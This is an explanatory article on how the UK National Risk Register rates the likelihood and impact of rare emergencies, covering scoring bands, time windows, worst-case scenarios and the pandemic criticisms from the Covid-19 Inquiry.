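# Likelihood bands in national risk registers: how governments rate rare catastrophes and where advanced AI has been placed

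## What a national risk register is and how to read one

A national risk register is a government's published list of the emergencies it considers most serious, with a rating of how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. The United Kingdom has published one since 2008. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, appeared on 14 July 2026. It is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), and the government wrote it for people in public services, businesses and voluntary organisations whose work includes preparing for emergencies.

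Entry 56 in the 2026 edition is a pandemic from an unknown pathogen. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), which accompanies the register, the UK government scores this risk 5 out of 5 for impact, or "catastrophic", and 4 out of 5 for likelihood. The likelihood score means that the government estimates a 5–25% chance of at least one such pandemic in the next five years. If that rate stayed constant, someone who managed a hospital for thirty years would have a chance of roughly one in four to four in five of having to deal with one.

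The impact score is less informative. In the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), a 5 covers any death toll above 1,000, with no upper limit, and a risk can also score highly for other kinds of harm, such as economic damage or disruption to essential services. To judge how large a response is needed, planners have to read the "reasonable worst-case scenario" behind the score, which is the worst plausible version of the risk after assessors have excluded highly unlikely variations. In the 2026 pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill. In the Cabinet Office's 2023 edition, 4% of people with symptoms need hospital care, 2.5% die, and the emergency stage lasts at least nine months. If half of a population of about 67 million fell ill, those rates would mean about 1.3 million hospital patients and 840,000 deaths. A health service can use the first figure to estimate how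 many beds and staff it needs.

### The matrix and its arithmetic

The government plots its ratings on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one axis and impact along the other. The pandemic is in the fourth likelihood column and the top impact row. The only other entry in that square is a failure of water infrastructure or loss of drinking water. Positions on the grid are judgements, and new analysis can change them substantially. The water entry had an impact score of 1, the lowest, in the 2025 edition, but the government raised it to 5, the highest, in 2026 because further analysis had found much larger effects on essential services than officials had expected.

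Each likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens at least once within an assessment window, which is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for deliberate attacks. Anyone comparing these figures with annual estimates from elsewhere has to convert them first. If the years are independent, an event with a 1% chance of happening in any one year has a 4.9% chance of happening at least once in five years (1 − 0.99⁵). On the same assumption, the pandemic's 5–25% corresponds to between about 1% and 5.6% a year.

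Both axes are logarithmic, so each step up the scale multiplies the quantity instead of adding a fixed amount to it. The government chose such scales so that very large differences would fit on one page. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) explains that each likelihood column stands for a range about five times higher than the column before. A risk that scores 4 is therefore about 25 times as likely as a risk that scores 2. Readers who treat the scores as ordinary numbers would wrongly conclude that it is only twice as likely.

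Analysts can compare a rare disaster with a more frequent, less harmful event by calculating expected loss, which is probability multiplied by harm. A flood with a 20% chance of killing 50 people has an expected loss of 10 deaths. The pandemic scenario has 840,000 deaths and a likelihood band of 5% to 25%, so its expected loss over five years ranges fivefold, from 42,000 to 210,000 deaths. The matrix does not show expected loss, so readers have to calculate it from the scenario's figures.

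### Who makes the assessment, and who uses it

The Cabinet Office runs the process, and since 2025 the work has belonged to its COBR Directorate, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, where ministers meet in a crisis. Each risk is assigned to a lead government department. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a Cabinet Office progress report on the plan of the same name, makes that department responsible for assessing both likelihood and impact. For a national power outage, the lead is the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. Panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, then challenge the department's assessment.

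An older methodology document, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published among its evidence, describes how risks were scored. Cabinet Office officials sent each department a spreadsheet, the department filled in the likelihood and expected harms, and the officials converted the entries into scores. The last full assessment before the 2023 register used 25,000 pieces of data. Under this system, the people who know the subject best make the estimates. They are also responsible for the preparations, so they have some stake in the result, which seems a good reason for having outside panels. The government's stated reason for the panels is to avoid groupthink.

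The public register follows the NSRA closely, but officials withhold some details for reasons of national security or commercial confidentiality. They also group some of the most sensitive risks and plot each group at the average of its members' scores. For instance, "Conventional attacks on infrastructure" is a single point on the 2025 matrix that represents several different attacks. Its likelihood score fell from 4 to 3 between the 2023 and 2025 editions, but readers can't tell from the matrix which attacks had become less likely.

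The government bases its National Resilience Planning Assumptions on the NSRA's scenarios. The National Capabilities Assessment then measures how ready the government is to meet those assumptions, across 23 response capabilities. In 2026, for the first time, a dedicated team had the job of challenging the assessment's conclusions, a practice known as red-teaming.

Much of the response to an emergency happens locally. England has 38 local resilience forums, which bring together an area's emergency services, local authorities and health providers. Wales has four, and Scotland and Northern Ireland have equivalents. The forums can use the classified NSRA as well as the public register. The London Borough of Hillingdon's *Multi Agency Community Risk Register* explains that the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires the main local responders to assess the risk of emergencies from time to time. The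 forums publish the results as community risk registers.

Some forums use the national scale directly. The *SRF CRR Matrix* (2025) from Staffordshire Prepared, the county's forum, has the same five percentage bands as the national matrix. The forums' priorities differ more than their scales do. Flooding, pandemics, power cuts and terrorism rank high everywhere, but Cumbria also plans for fuel deliveries to remote villages, Warwickshire for an accident at the Kingsbury oil terminal, and Northamptonshire for trouble at the Silverstone racing circuit.

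Businesses learn about the government's risk assessments mainly through the public register. The government suggests that companies use the pandemic entry to plan for long staff absences and interrupted supply chains, and the power outage entry to check that critical sites have working backup generators. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article from the BCI, a professional body for business continuity managers, singled out the pandemic and the loss of drinking water as the most severe risks in the new matrix. It is natural to focus on the most severe risks, but a company that depends on satellite navigation or on a single port may have more to fear from an entry in the middle of the matrix.

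### From 2008 to 2026

The UK's classified risk assessment is older than its public register. Roger Hargreaves, head of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit then in charge, told a House of Lords committee that the process had been running since about 2005. The government published the first public register in August 2008, fulfilling a commitment in that year's National Security Strategy. The Cabinet Office's news release, *National Risk Register* (2008), said the aim was to make people more aware of the risks and to encourage individuals and organisations to think about their own preparedness. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2010) likewise offered guidance to families and communities. The 2023 and 2025 editions, however, state that they are not aimed at the general public, and households now get advice from a separate website, GOV.UK/Prepare.

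Covid-19 prompted the largest changes. In December 2021 a House of Lords committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. According to UK Parliament's announcement, *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*, the committee found the country's risk management system deficient and too inflexible for the most serious risks, and criticised the government's assessments as centralised and opaque. The government was already reviewing its methods, with the Royal Academy of Engineering as an outside critic. The 2023 register was the first since 2008 to match the structure and content of the NSRA. It covered 89 risks, assessed non-malicious ones over a longer period than before, and dropped long-term problems that earlier editions had included.

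The UK government previously reassessed the risks in its register in periodic rounds. Its *National Risk Register 2025*, published in January 2025, was the first edition to draw on a "dynamic" process, in which departments can update a single risk when the evidence changes. Two neighbouring points on the matrix may therefore rest on evidence of different ages.

The July 2026 edition has 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. The linked scenarios appear to be further versions of listed risks, such as the tidal, river and surface-water forms of flooding, since the lettered entries on the matrix account for exactly eight extras. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), lists seven new risks, including interference in the democratic process and cyber attacks on water infrastructure. The Cabinet Office removed one risk, the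 disruption of Russian gas supplies, because the UK now relies less on Russian gas. The methods are due to change again from 2027, when the Cabinet Office will apply the lessons of a review of how it produces the NSRA. One aim of the review is to consider several scenarios for each risk.

### Planning for consequences

The Cabinet Office describes the register as a planning tool rather than a prediction. It covers only acute risks, which are discrete events that call for an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks gradually damage the economy, security or way of life over years. The government assesses 26 of them separately in its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), including climate change and the effects of artificial intelligence. Chronic risks can make acute ones worse. For example, a pandemic would kill more people if antibiotics no longer worked against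 the bacterial infections that follow it.

Even among acute risks, the NSRA is "pragmatically selective", according to the methodology document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. When a department proposed a new risk, a cross-government steering group considered whether its consequences were unique, whether it was much more likely than existing risks with similar consequences, and how its place on the matrix would affect contingency planning. Officials could leave out a scenario because it would do too little harm, because it was too improbable, because the evidence was thin, or because a likelier risk would have much the same effects. A danger's absence from the register is therefore weak evidence that officials think it negligible.

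The register is selective because very different emergencies put similar demands on responders. A flood, a chemical leak and a collapsing dam can all force thousands of people out of their homes, and the same rest centres, transport and blankets can be used in each case. The government calls these shared effects common consequences. It keeps general capabilities, including national stockpiles and expert response teams, to deal with them whatever the cause. Much of the response may therefore already be in place for an emergency that isn't on the register.

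Likelihood scores still affect planning under this approach. The same document divides the matrix into coloured zones. Risks in the red zone, where likelihood and impact are both high, will probably need their own plans. Generic planning covers risks with limited or moderate impact. For risks with significant impact but lower likelihood, officials decide case by case whether to write a dedicated plan, so a low likelihood score can contribute to a severe risk going without one.

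The method depends on the chosen scenario fairly representing a wider set of dangers, and the pandemic entry has already been a test of this. Before 2023 the government based the entry on an influenza-like illness. It reasonably assumed that a plan for influenza would overlap considerably with a plan for any other disease that spreads easily through the air. After Covid-19 the government replaced the influenza scenario with a more general one, and the Cabinet Office now says that its approach covers all five routes of disease transmission.

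## What exactly is being rated: the worst-case scenario and the time window

Officials choose a scenario and a time window before anyone estimates a probability, so each score on the UK matrix applies only to that scenario and window. For example, the government gives a 5–25% chance that a pandemic in which about half the population falls ill will begin within the next five years. A milder pandemic would be more likely than a deadlier one, and either would be more likely over twenty years than over two.

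### Choosing the scenario

The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) defines a reasonable worst-case scenario as the "worst plausible manifestation" of a risk. In older guidance, the Cabinet Office asked departments for a "challenging yet plausible" scenario based on evidence such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent. It wanted the same kind of scenario from every department so that nobody would compare the best case of one risk with the worst case of another.

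Neither definition gives a numerical threshold for "plausible", apart from a very low minimum likelihood for including a scenario. The department responsible for the risk decides how severe a scenario can be and still count as plausible, and expert panels can challenge its choice. That choice largely determines the likelihood score, because most hazards vary in size and larger events are rarer.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a hazard has a 30% chance of killing at least 100 people in the next five years, and that each tenfold rise in the death toll divides the chance by five. The chance of at least D deaths is then roughly 0.3 × (D/100)^−0.7, which gives these scores on the UK scale:

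| Scenario | Chance of at least one in five years | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 deaths or more | 30% | 5 |
| 1,000 deaths or more | 6% | 4 |
| 10,000 deaths or more | 1.2% | 3 |
| 100,000 deaths or more | 0.24% | 2 |
| 1,000,000 deaths or more | 0.048% | 1 |

The hazard is the same in every row, yet a department could report any likelihood score on the scale, depending on the row it chose. The impact score corrects for this only up to a point, because the top score covers every death toll above 1,000. A department that moved its scenario from 10,000 deaths to a million would lower the likelihood score by two steps without raising the impact score for deaths, so the risk would look less serious even though the scenario was worse.

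The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* acknowledged part of this problem, warning that a single scenario for a group of related dangers can "mask cumulative risk". Among animal diseases, for example, foot and mouth had the greatest potential impact, but African swine fever, avian influenza and bluetongue were each more likely to break out. A low score for a foot and mouth epidemic was therefore a poor guide to the chance of some exotic disease arriving.

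It is also somewhat unclear which event the percentage describes. The chance of any precisely described disaster is close to zero, so the figure makes sense only as the chance of something about that bad or worse. Officials have not always used it that way. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* reproduces a note that Matt Hancock's department gave him when he became health secretary in July 2018. The note put the likelihood of a pandemic at 3% in any given year, "based on 3 pandemics in the 20th century", and the reasonable worst case at 750,000 deaths.

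The 3% is the annual frequency of pandemics of any severity, but the 750,000 deaths are for a very severe one. In 2019 the Cabinet Office described its influenza scenario as similar to the 1918 pandemic and said that milder pandemics had a higher likelihood than the one it quoted. If only one of the century's three pandemics was that severe, the matching rate would be nearer 1% a year. Over five years, 3% a year gives a 14% chance, which scores 4 on today's scale, and 1% a year gives 4.9%, which scores 3. A single event is a poor basis for a rate, but the example shows that the score can depend on whether officials count all pandemics or only very severe ones.

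### Converting a window into an annual rate

For accidents and natural hazards, departments estimate the likelihood from data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, the Cabinet Office says assessors judge a hostile group's intent, its capability and the vulnerability of its targets, then combine the three into one percentage.

To compare the two kinds of risk, a reader has to convert both to annual rates. If p is the chance in any one year, P is the chance over T years, and the years are independent, then P = 1 − (1 − p)^T. Rearranging gives:

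annual probability = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

Applied to the boundaries between the UK's likelihood scores, with a five-year window for accidents and hazards and a two-year window for attacks, the formula gives:

| Chance over the whole window | Annual chance, five-year window | Annual chance, two-year window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.04% (1 in 2,500) | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| 1% | 0.2% (1 in 500) | 0.5% (1 in 200) |
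| 5% | 1.0% (about 1 in 100) | 2.5% (1 in 40) |
| 25% | 5.6% (1 in 18) | 13.4% (about 1 in 7) |

An attack at the same point in the same column as an accident is therefore about two and a half times as likely in any one year. Conversely, an attack and an accident that are equally likely in any one year can get different scores. If each has a 2% chance per year, the accident has a 9.6% chance over five years and scores 4, while the attack has a 4% chance over two years and scores 3.

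The Cabinet Office says it uses one scale for both kinds of risk to allow like-for-like comparison. The scale allows this for the chance over each window but not for the chance next year, which someone dividing an annual budget between flood defences and security guards would want to know.

The UK government explains in its 2026 guide that it assesses malicious risks over two years and other risks over five because malicious threats can change much more quickly. This is a good reason not to forecast attacks five years ahead, since few analysts could say what a terrorist group will want or be able to do by then. It is a weaker reason for publishing the two sets of results over different periods, because officials could still look only two years ahead for attacks and convert both sets to annual rates.

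Readers can use the formula to correct for different time windows, but they have no formula for another bias in the scores. In 2019 the Cabinet Office noted that its intelligence methods tended to push malicious risks towards the high-likelihood side of the matrix, and that it was typically less confident in those scores. A shorter window has the opposite effect, lowering the likelihood scores of attacks.

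The conversion also assumes a constant rate, which is least reliable for the risks that change fastest. For example, an attack whose chance is 1% this year and doubles every year has about a 3% chance over two years, which converts to 1.5% a year and scores 3. Over five years its chance is 28%, enough for a 5, and in the fifth year alone it is 16%. A two-year window would leave out most of that risk until it was close.

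Whether a pandemic counts as malicious depends on how it starts. One that began with an accidental laboratory leak would be non-malicious and have a five-year window. If someone released the same pathogen on purpose, the window would be two years.

### How the windows changed

Before 2019 the UK had two classified risk assessments. The National Risk Assessment covered domestic emergencies over five years, and an earlier National Security Risk Assessment covered wider threats, including international ones, over 20 years. The Cabinet Office merged them in 2019 to compare accidents with attacks and domestic risks with foreign ones. The merged assessment included only scenarios with a credible possibility of happening within two years. The 20-year view moved to an annex of papers on future trends.

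The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Academy comments on government response to Covid Inquiry module* notes that the public register also looked two years ahead in this period. During the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), the astronomer Lord Rees objected that two years was not enough when threats such as engineered pandemics and massive cyber attacks were surely rising each year, and suggested planning perhaps 20 years ahead. Another member of the Lords committee that had investigated the system said it was biased against low-likelihood, high-impact risks.

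By the time of that debate, officials had lengthened the window for non-malicious risks to five years in the classified 2022 assessment, and the public register followed in August 2023. The change seems to have been at least partly a response to outside criticism. In *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), UK ministers said they had considered the committee's recommendations alongside the Royal Academy of Engineering's review, and that several hundred people and organisations had contributed. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, welcomed the longer window when the register appeared.

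A longer window raises likelihoods even if the world stays the same. On today's scale, the accident with a 2% annual chance would have moved up from 3 to 4 when the rule changed. Ratings had also moved in 2019, when the Cabinet Office told readers that new methods had shifted heavy snow, storms, pandemic influenza and animal disease on the matrix. Anyone comparing editions has to check whether the method changed before concluding that a danger has grown.

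### How the UK rated pandemics before Covid-19

Pandemic influenza topped the UK's list of civil emergencies from 2005 until Covid-19 arrived. Until then, officials consistently assessed only two scenarios for human infectious disease. In the influenza scenario, half the population fell ill and 750,000 people died; the 2019 assessment raised the deaths to 820,000. The other scenario was an "emerging infectious disease", for which the 2014 and 2019 assessments assumed 2,000 casualties and 200 deaths.

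Covid-19 fell in the wide gap between the two. It killed about 51,000 people in the UK in its first six months, despite a national lockdown, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026).

Officials had modelled the smaller scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that infected just over 8,000 people worldwide in 2002–03 before health authorities contained it. In pages of the 2016 National Risk Assessment that the Inquiry has published (Cabinet Office, 2024), they expected a disease of this kind to reach returning travellers, their families and hospital staff, and thought sustained spread in the UK unlikely. They had low confidence in this assessment and high confidence in the one for influenza. In the 2019 edition, they acknowledged that a different pathogen, including an airborne one, might not behave like the earlier outbreaks, but they did not add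 a pandemic-scale scenario for such a pathogen.

The two scenarios also made opposite assumptions about the response. The influenza scenario assumed that countermeasures would have no effect, because officials could not predict how well they would work against an unknown virus, whereas the emerging-disease scenario assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. The purpose of a reasonable worst case was to avoid comparing the worst version of one risk with a favourable version of another, but the method came close to doing that here.

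These choices affected what the government prepared. If influenza will infect half the country whatever anyone does, planners need mortuary space and cover for absent staff, and have little reason to build a mass testing system. Hancock told the Inquiry that the assumption was a fundamental failure of "doctrine". Sir Christopher Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, only "half" agreed. He believed the government had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but that it was still sensible to plan for everything else failing.

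The emerging-disease entry may also have been falsely reassuring. Assessments between 2008 and 2019 repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When the UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for the plan, it received only interim plans that two public health agencies had written for their own part in a response. The Inquiry was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

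### The Inquiry's criticisms and the government's reply

In July 2024 the Inquiry listed five flaws in the UK's approach to risk assessment. Officials had relied too heavily on a single scenario, planned to cope with a disease instead of stopping it, and paid too little attention to how one emergency can set off others. They had also neglected long-term risks and vulnerable people, and had failed to connect the assessment with actual plans. On the first flaw, the Inquiry called the absence of a coronavirus pandemic from the assessments a "fundamental error". It disagreed with witnesses who had described Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. It pointed out that SARS and a related coronavirus, MERS, had both caused outbreaks in the previous two decades.

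Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, gave the best defence of the old approach. She told the Inquiry that it was not reasonable to plan for everything, so the system built general capabilities and relied on adapting them quickly. Several pandemic scenarios would have taken more staff than the secretariat had. Each scenario did add a lot of work, since departments had to score it against a long list of separate harms. But the secretariat did not need extra scenarios for every entry. Adding two or three for the few risks that could affect the whole country would have been a much smaller job, and the risk that officials ranked highest was an obvious place to start.

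A single scenario can also mislead people during a crisis. Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the swine flu response in 2010, was concerned that people might mistake the reasonable worst case for a prediction. According to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, Lord Sedwill, the cabinet secretary when Covid-19 began, said the government was slow to act because it focused on how likely the worst case was and gave too little thought to what was likely to happen.

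The Royal Academy of Engineering recommended in 2021 that officials generate a range of scenarios for each risk and stop using likelihood as the main way of setting priorities, because likelihood is hard to estimate with confidence. The Inquiry agreed with both points. It reasoned that governments have to plan for unlikely events too, and that a low likelihood score makes that planning easy to put off.

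In its reply, the UK Government (2025) accepted that planning should not depend on one scenario. It said that departments already had to consider several when assessing impact, and promised to make the variations more prominent. It also defended the reasonable worst case as the right benchmark for general capabilities. This defence has some merit, because a stockpile has to be a particular size and a hospital planner has to order a particular number of beds. But setting the size of a stockpile is separate from scoring likelihood, so the government could keep one scenario as its benchmark and still publish the chances of a milder and a deadlier one beside it.

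The government also committed to piloting, by 2026, an assessment of how well prepared the country is for a risk instead of how likely the risk is. By July 2025 the UK Government (2025) had started developing the pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering and was assembling academics and industry experts to advise on it. It planned to begin its wider review of the method late that year.

The UK Health Security Agency's June 2026 assessment describes several scenarios, including an avian influenza outbreak with 2,000 cases and 500 deaths, a coronavirus pandemic with 100,000 deaths in its first year, and an influenza pandemic in which half the population falls ill. GB News's *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat* reported that the agency puts the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic above 25% over five years. That would be a band higher than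 the national register's figure for a pandemic from any unknown pathogen, even though the register's category is broader. Severity may explain part of the difference, because the agency's coronavirus scenario is much milder than the register's pandemic, and a milder event should be more likely.

### The pandemic that "reasonable" excludes

The current pandemic scenario is more general than the old influenza one but hardly more severe. In 2016 officials assumed 750,000 deaths among 30 million people who fell ill, and in 2019 they assumed 820,000 among 32.8 million. A recent UK Government policy paper on pandemic preparedness now gives 840,000 deaths, with half the population ill. In all three cases, about 2.5% of the people who fall ill die. Covid-19 changed the government's assumptions about which pathogen might come and how it might spread, but not the death rate it had assumed for influenza.

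The detailed influenza assessment from 2016, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published, shows that officials knew pandemics "significantly more serious" than the reasonable worst case could happen. It states that there was no known link between how easily a virus spreads and how ill it makes people, so a new strain could be both highly contagious and very severe.

A disease that infected as many people as the 2026 scenario assumes, and killed 25% of them, would kill more than 8 million people in the UK. No score on the matrix covers that event. The Cabinet Office adds scenarios to an entry when their effects, or the planning they need, would be substantially different, which is why flooding has three points on the matrix. The pandemic has only one, although a disease ten times as deadly would surely need different planning. The 2019 scenario assumed that up to a fifth of workers would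 be absent in the worst weeks. With a far higher death rate, many healthy people would probably refuse to go to work as well, including some who run hospitals and power stations.

The argument for leaving such a pandemic out is that preparing fully for the most extreme version of every risk would be ruinously expensive, and that general capabilities offer some protection against events that nobody has scored. How much the omission matters depends on how quickly the odds fall as the death toll rises. If a tenfold rise in deaths makes an event a hundred times rarer, the most extreme events add little to the expected loss.

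On the illustrative curve given earlier, a tenfold rise in deaths makes an event only five times rarer, so the largest events dominate the expected death toll. Events that kill a million people or more contribute at least 480 expected deaths over five years (0.048% × 1,000,000), while those that kill between 100 and 1,000 contribute at most 240 (24% × 1,000). Three influenza pandemics in a century are far too few to show which kind of curve real pandemics follow.

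The national register scores "Disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a future pandemic from an unknown pathogen. The UKHSA uses a similar method but declined to score Disease X, because it did not consider the method appropriate for an entirely hypothetical threat. It expects a real Disease X to resemble one of its existing scenarios, but concedes this is not guaranteed.

The Inquiry wanted scenarios "up to and beyond the reasonable worst case". The government has so far committed only to more prominent variations and additional scenarios, which could all describe pandemics milder than the one in its existing scenario.

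## The five likelihood bands and the impact scale

Once a department has chosen a scenario, it estimates the percentage chance of that scenario happening within the time window. The band that percentage falls into gives the likelihood score. The UK government used the following bands in its 2025 register and kept them in 2026.

| Likelihood score | Chance over the window | In odds | Intelligence yardstick |
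|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% | More than 1 in 4 | Five terms, from "unlikely" (25–35%) to "almost certain" (95–100%) |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1 in 20 to 1 in 4 | "Highly unlikely" (5–25%) |
| 3 | 1–5% | 1 in 100 to 1 in 20 | "Remote chance" (0–5%) |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 1 in 500 to 1 in 100 | "Remote chance" (0–5%) |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Less than 1 in 500 | "Remote chance" (0–5%) |

The last column shows the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) yardstick, a list of phrases with agreed percentage ranges. UK intelligence analysts use it so that readers know what they mean by a word such as "unlikely".

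Each boundary between bands is five times the one below it, but the likelihoods of two risks in neighbouring bands can differ by much more or much less than a factor of five. An accident with a 1.1% chance scores 3 and one with a 0.9% chance scores 2, although they are almost equally likely. An accident with a 4.9% chance also scores 3, but it is more than twenty times as likely as one with a 0.22% chance, which scores 2.

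The highest likelihood score starts at only 25%. The government says this is because every risk in the assessment is fairly unlikely. The 2025 matrix supports this to some extent, since only six of the 45 points in its "limited" and "moderate" impact rows have a likelihood score of 5. Arithmetic is another reason, because another fivefold step from 25% would end at 125%. The top band therefore covers everything from a one in four chance to near certainty, and a risk with the highest score may still be more likely not to happen.

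The lowest band has no printed lower limit, so its members can differ in likelihood by far more than a factor of five.

The band labels can also cause confusion. In its 2026 guide, the UK government describes the pandemic's 5–25% chance as "high". The Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026) uses the same label for that band, but on the intelligence yardstick the same range is "highly unlikely". Both descriptions are defensible, because a 15% chance is high for a national catastrophe and low for an ordinary event. But a hospital manager who hears only the words could take the chance to be high or low, so quoting the percentages is safer.

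### From evidence to a likelihood score

In the 2025 register, a rail accident and a "strategic hostage taking" both score 2 for likelihood and 2 for impact, so they share a square on the matrix. Officials estimate the two likelihoods using different methods.

The register does not give the department's calculation for the rail accident, but a simple version might start with past accidents, adjusted for improvements in signalling and trains. Suppose these suggest that a crash as bad as the scenario happens once in 800 years. The chance is then 0.125% each year, or about 0.6% over the five-year window, which scores 2. If the right figure were once in 400 years, the five-year chance would be about 1.2% and the score would be 3. Very severe accidents are so rare that historical records alone may not settle which figure is better, so modelling and expert analysis matter most in these cases.

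The likelihood of the hostage taking depends on judgements of intent, capability and vulnerability, which have come from different organisations. In a methodology document from about 2016, the Cabinet Office (2024) explained that the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre agreed the scores for intent and capability, while the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure usually agreed the score for vulnerability. For cyber attacks, the Centre for Cyber Assessments assessed intent and capability. This division makes sense because people who study terrorist groups don't usually know how well a building is protected.

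The government has not published the formula that turns the three judgements into one percentage. One natural way would be to multiply probabilities. If there were a 20% chance that a group would want to take hostages, a 15% chance that such a group would have the means, and a 20% chance that the target's protection would then fail, the overall chance would be 0.6%, which scores 2, like the rail accident.

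Small errors in the three judgements can multiply into a large one. The overall chance would be 4.8%, which scores 3, if each of the three probabilities were twice as high, and under 0.1%, which scores 1, if each were half as high. Errors might cancel out, but analysts who underestimate a group's intent could easily underestimate its capability too, because both judgements may rest on the same intelligence.

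All three results fall under the yardstick's "remote chance", which covers 0% to 5% and so spans the three lowest bands of the register. An analyst who reports only a remote chance of an attack has not given officials enough information to choose between scores of 1, 2 and 3. Somebody must have made a more precise estimate to place the hostage taking at 2.

At the other end, the yardstick is much finer than the register, with five terms for chances above 25%, all of which score 5 in the register. Intelligence analysts often need to distinguish a likely event from an almost certain one, such as when they advise on whether a foreign army is about to invade. The register mostly deals with unlikely events, for which the yardstick has too few terms.

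### Confidence ratings and expert challenge

Some of these estimates rest on much better evidence than others. The Cabinet Office therefore gives each likelihood and impact score a confidence rating, which depends on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside events that could change the result. The page for each risk shows the uncertainty as lines extending from the plotted dot.

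The main matrix leaves these lines out, so a well-studied flood and a poorly understood attack look equally certain there. The individual pages include the lines, but the methodology chapter does not explain what range they stand for, such as whether the true likelihood should lie within them nine times out of ten. Readers can therefore tell that officials are less sure about one risk than another, but can't turn the lines into a range of probabilities.

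A danger can also come in milder and more severe forms, which is a separate matter from uncertainty about a single scenario. In its 2016 method, the Cabinet Office asked departments for three versions of each risk: the reasonable worst case, an "upper range" that would do more harm but was less likely, and a "lower range" that would do less harm but was more likely. A diagram in the document plots all three on the matrix. Officials had therefore designed a way to show how likelihood changes with severity years before the Covid-19 Inquiry called for more scenarios.

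Outside experts provide another check. The UK government lists five tasks for them: adding to or correcting the information that departments submit, identifying areas of uncertainty, resolving inconsistencies in impact scores, improving how impacts are communicated, and pointing out relevant long-term trends. Two of these tasks are specifically about impact and none is specifically about likelihood, though the first two could cover either. The 2023 method also emphasised impact, with the Cabinet Office setting up "thematic impact review groups". Some of these groups reviewed a family of risks, such as cyber attacks. Others reviewed one type of harm across many risks, such as environmental damage, and one looked at effects on vulnerable people.

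A group that compares the same harm across many risks can notice when two departments have scored similar damage differently. A similar group for likelihood could check, for example, whether all the risks that score 2 are about equally likely. The published method does not describe a group that does this for likelihood.

Under the 2016 rules, the experts could recommend changes, but departments kept control of the final assessment. Departments had to respond to each recommendation and give a clear reason if they rejected it, which left a record of any disagreement.

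### Averaging the scores of grouped risks

The average scores that the government uses to plot groups of sensitive risks can be very misleading on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose a group consists of two attacks, one with a 0.1% chance and one with a 40% chance. Their scores are 1 and 5, so the group's average is 3, which a reader will take to mean a chance of 1–5%. The average of the two probabilities is about 20%, which would score 4. If the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one happens is slightly over 40% (1 − 0.999 × 0.6), which would score 5. Someone planning for this type of attack probably wants to know that last chance, which the matrix would understate by a factor of eight or more.

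A larger group can make the problem worse. Adding three more attacks with a 0.1% chance each would lower the average score to 1.8, which rounds to 2. The matrix would then imply a chance of 0.2–1%, even though an attack could happen in more ways than before.

Averaging impact scores has the same effect, and averaging both likelihood and impact can produce a point that matches no risk in the group. For example, a very unlikely attack that would kill thousands might score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, while a frequent attack that does little harm might score 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact. Both scores average 3, which is the rating for a moderately harmful event with a chance of a few per cent.

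The averages also make changes between editions difficult to interpret. The likelihood score for conventional attacks on infrastructure fell in 2025, but the group's membership may also have changed. The 2023 register had an entry for a malicious attack on chemicals infrastructure, and the 2025 register does not. If that attack was in the group, removing it could have lowered the average without any change in the threat.

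Earlier registers handled groups differently. In the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2013), officials judged which position best reflected the risks in a group. In the 2017 edition, they said they took care not to undervalue the most serious ones. By 2020 the UK government had adopted the average. An average is more consistent than a judgement and harder for officials to adjust to suit themselves, but unlike the 2017 approach, it does not guard against undervaluing the most serious risk in a group.

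The government has good reasons to keep some individual scores secret, since an attacker could use them to find the targets that look weakest. It could still publish the chance that at least one attack in a group will happen. This would reveal little about any particular target and would be more useful to a business than the average.

### The impact scale

Assessors score each scenario for seven kinds of harm:

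- human welfare, including deaths, injuries, mental health effects and evacuations
- behaviour, including public outrage and changes in what people do
- essential services, such as transport, healthcare, food, water and energy
- the economy
- the environment
- security, including effects on the police, the armed forces and the borders
- international relations and order.

Each of the seven kinds of harm gets a score from 0 to 5, depending on how serious, widespread and long-lasting it would be. Officials then combine these scores into one overall impact score from 1 to 5. The 2025 register gives example thresholds for three measures.

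| Impact score | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (minor) | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 (limited) | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 (moderate) | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 (significant) | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 (catastrophic) | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions |

The casualty ranges overlap slightly. Every other casualty limit is exactly twice the limit for deaths, so the "18" in the first row is probably a misprint for 16.

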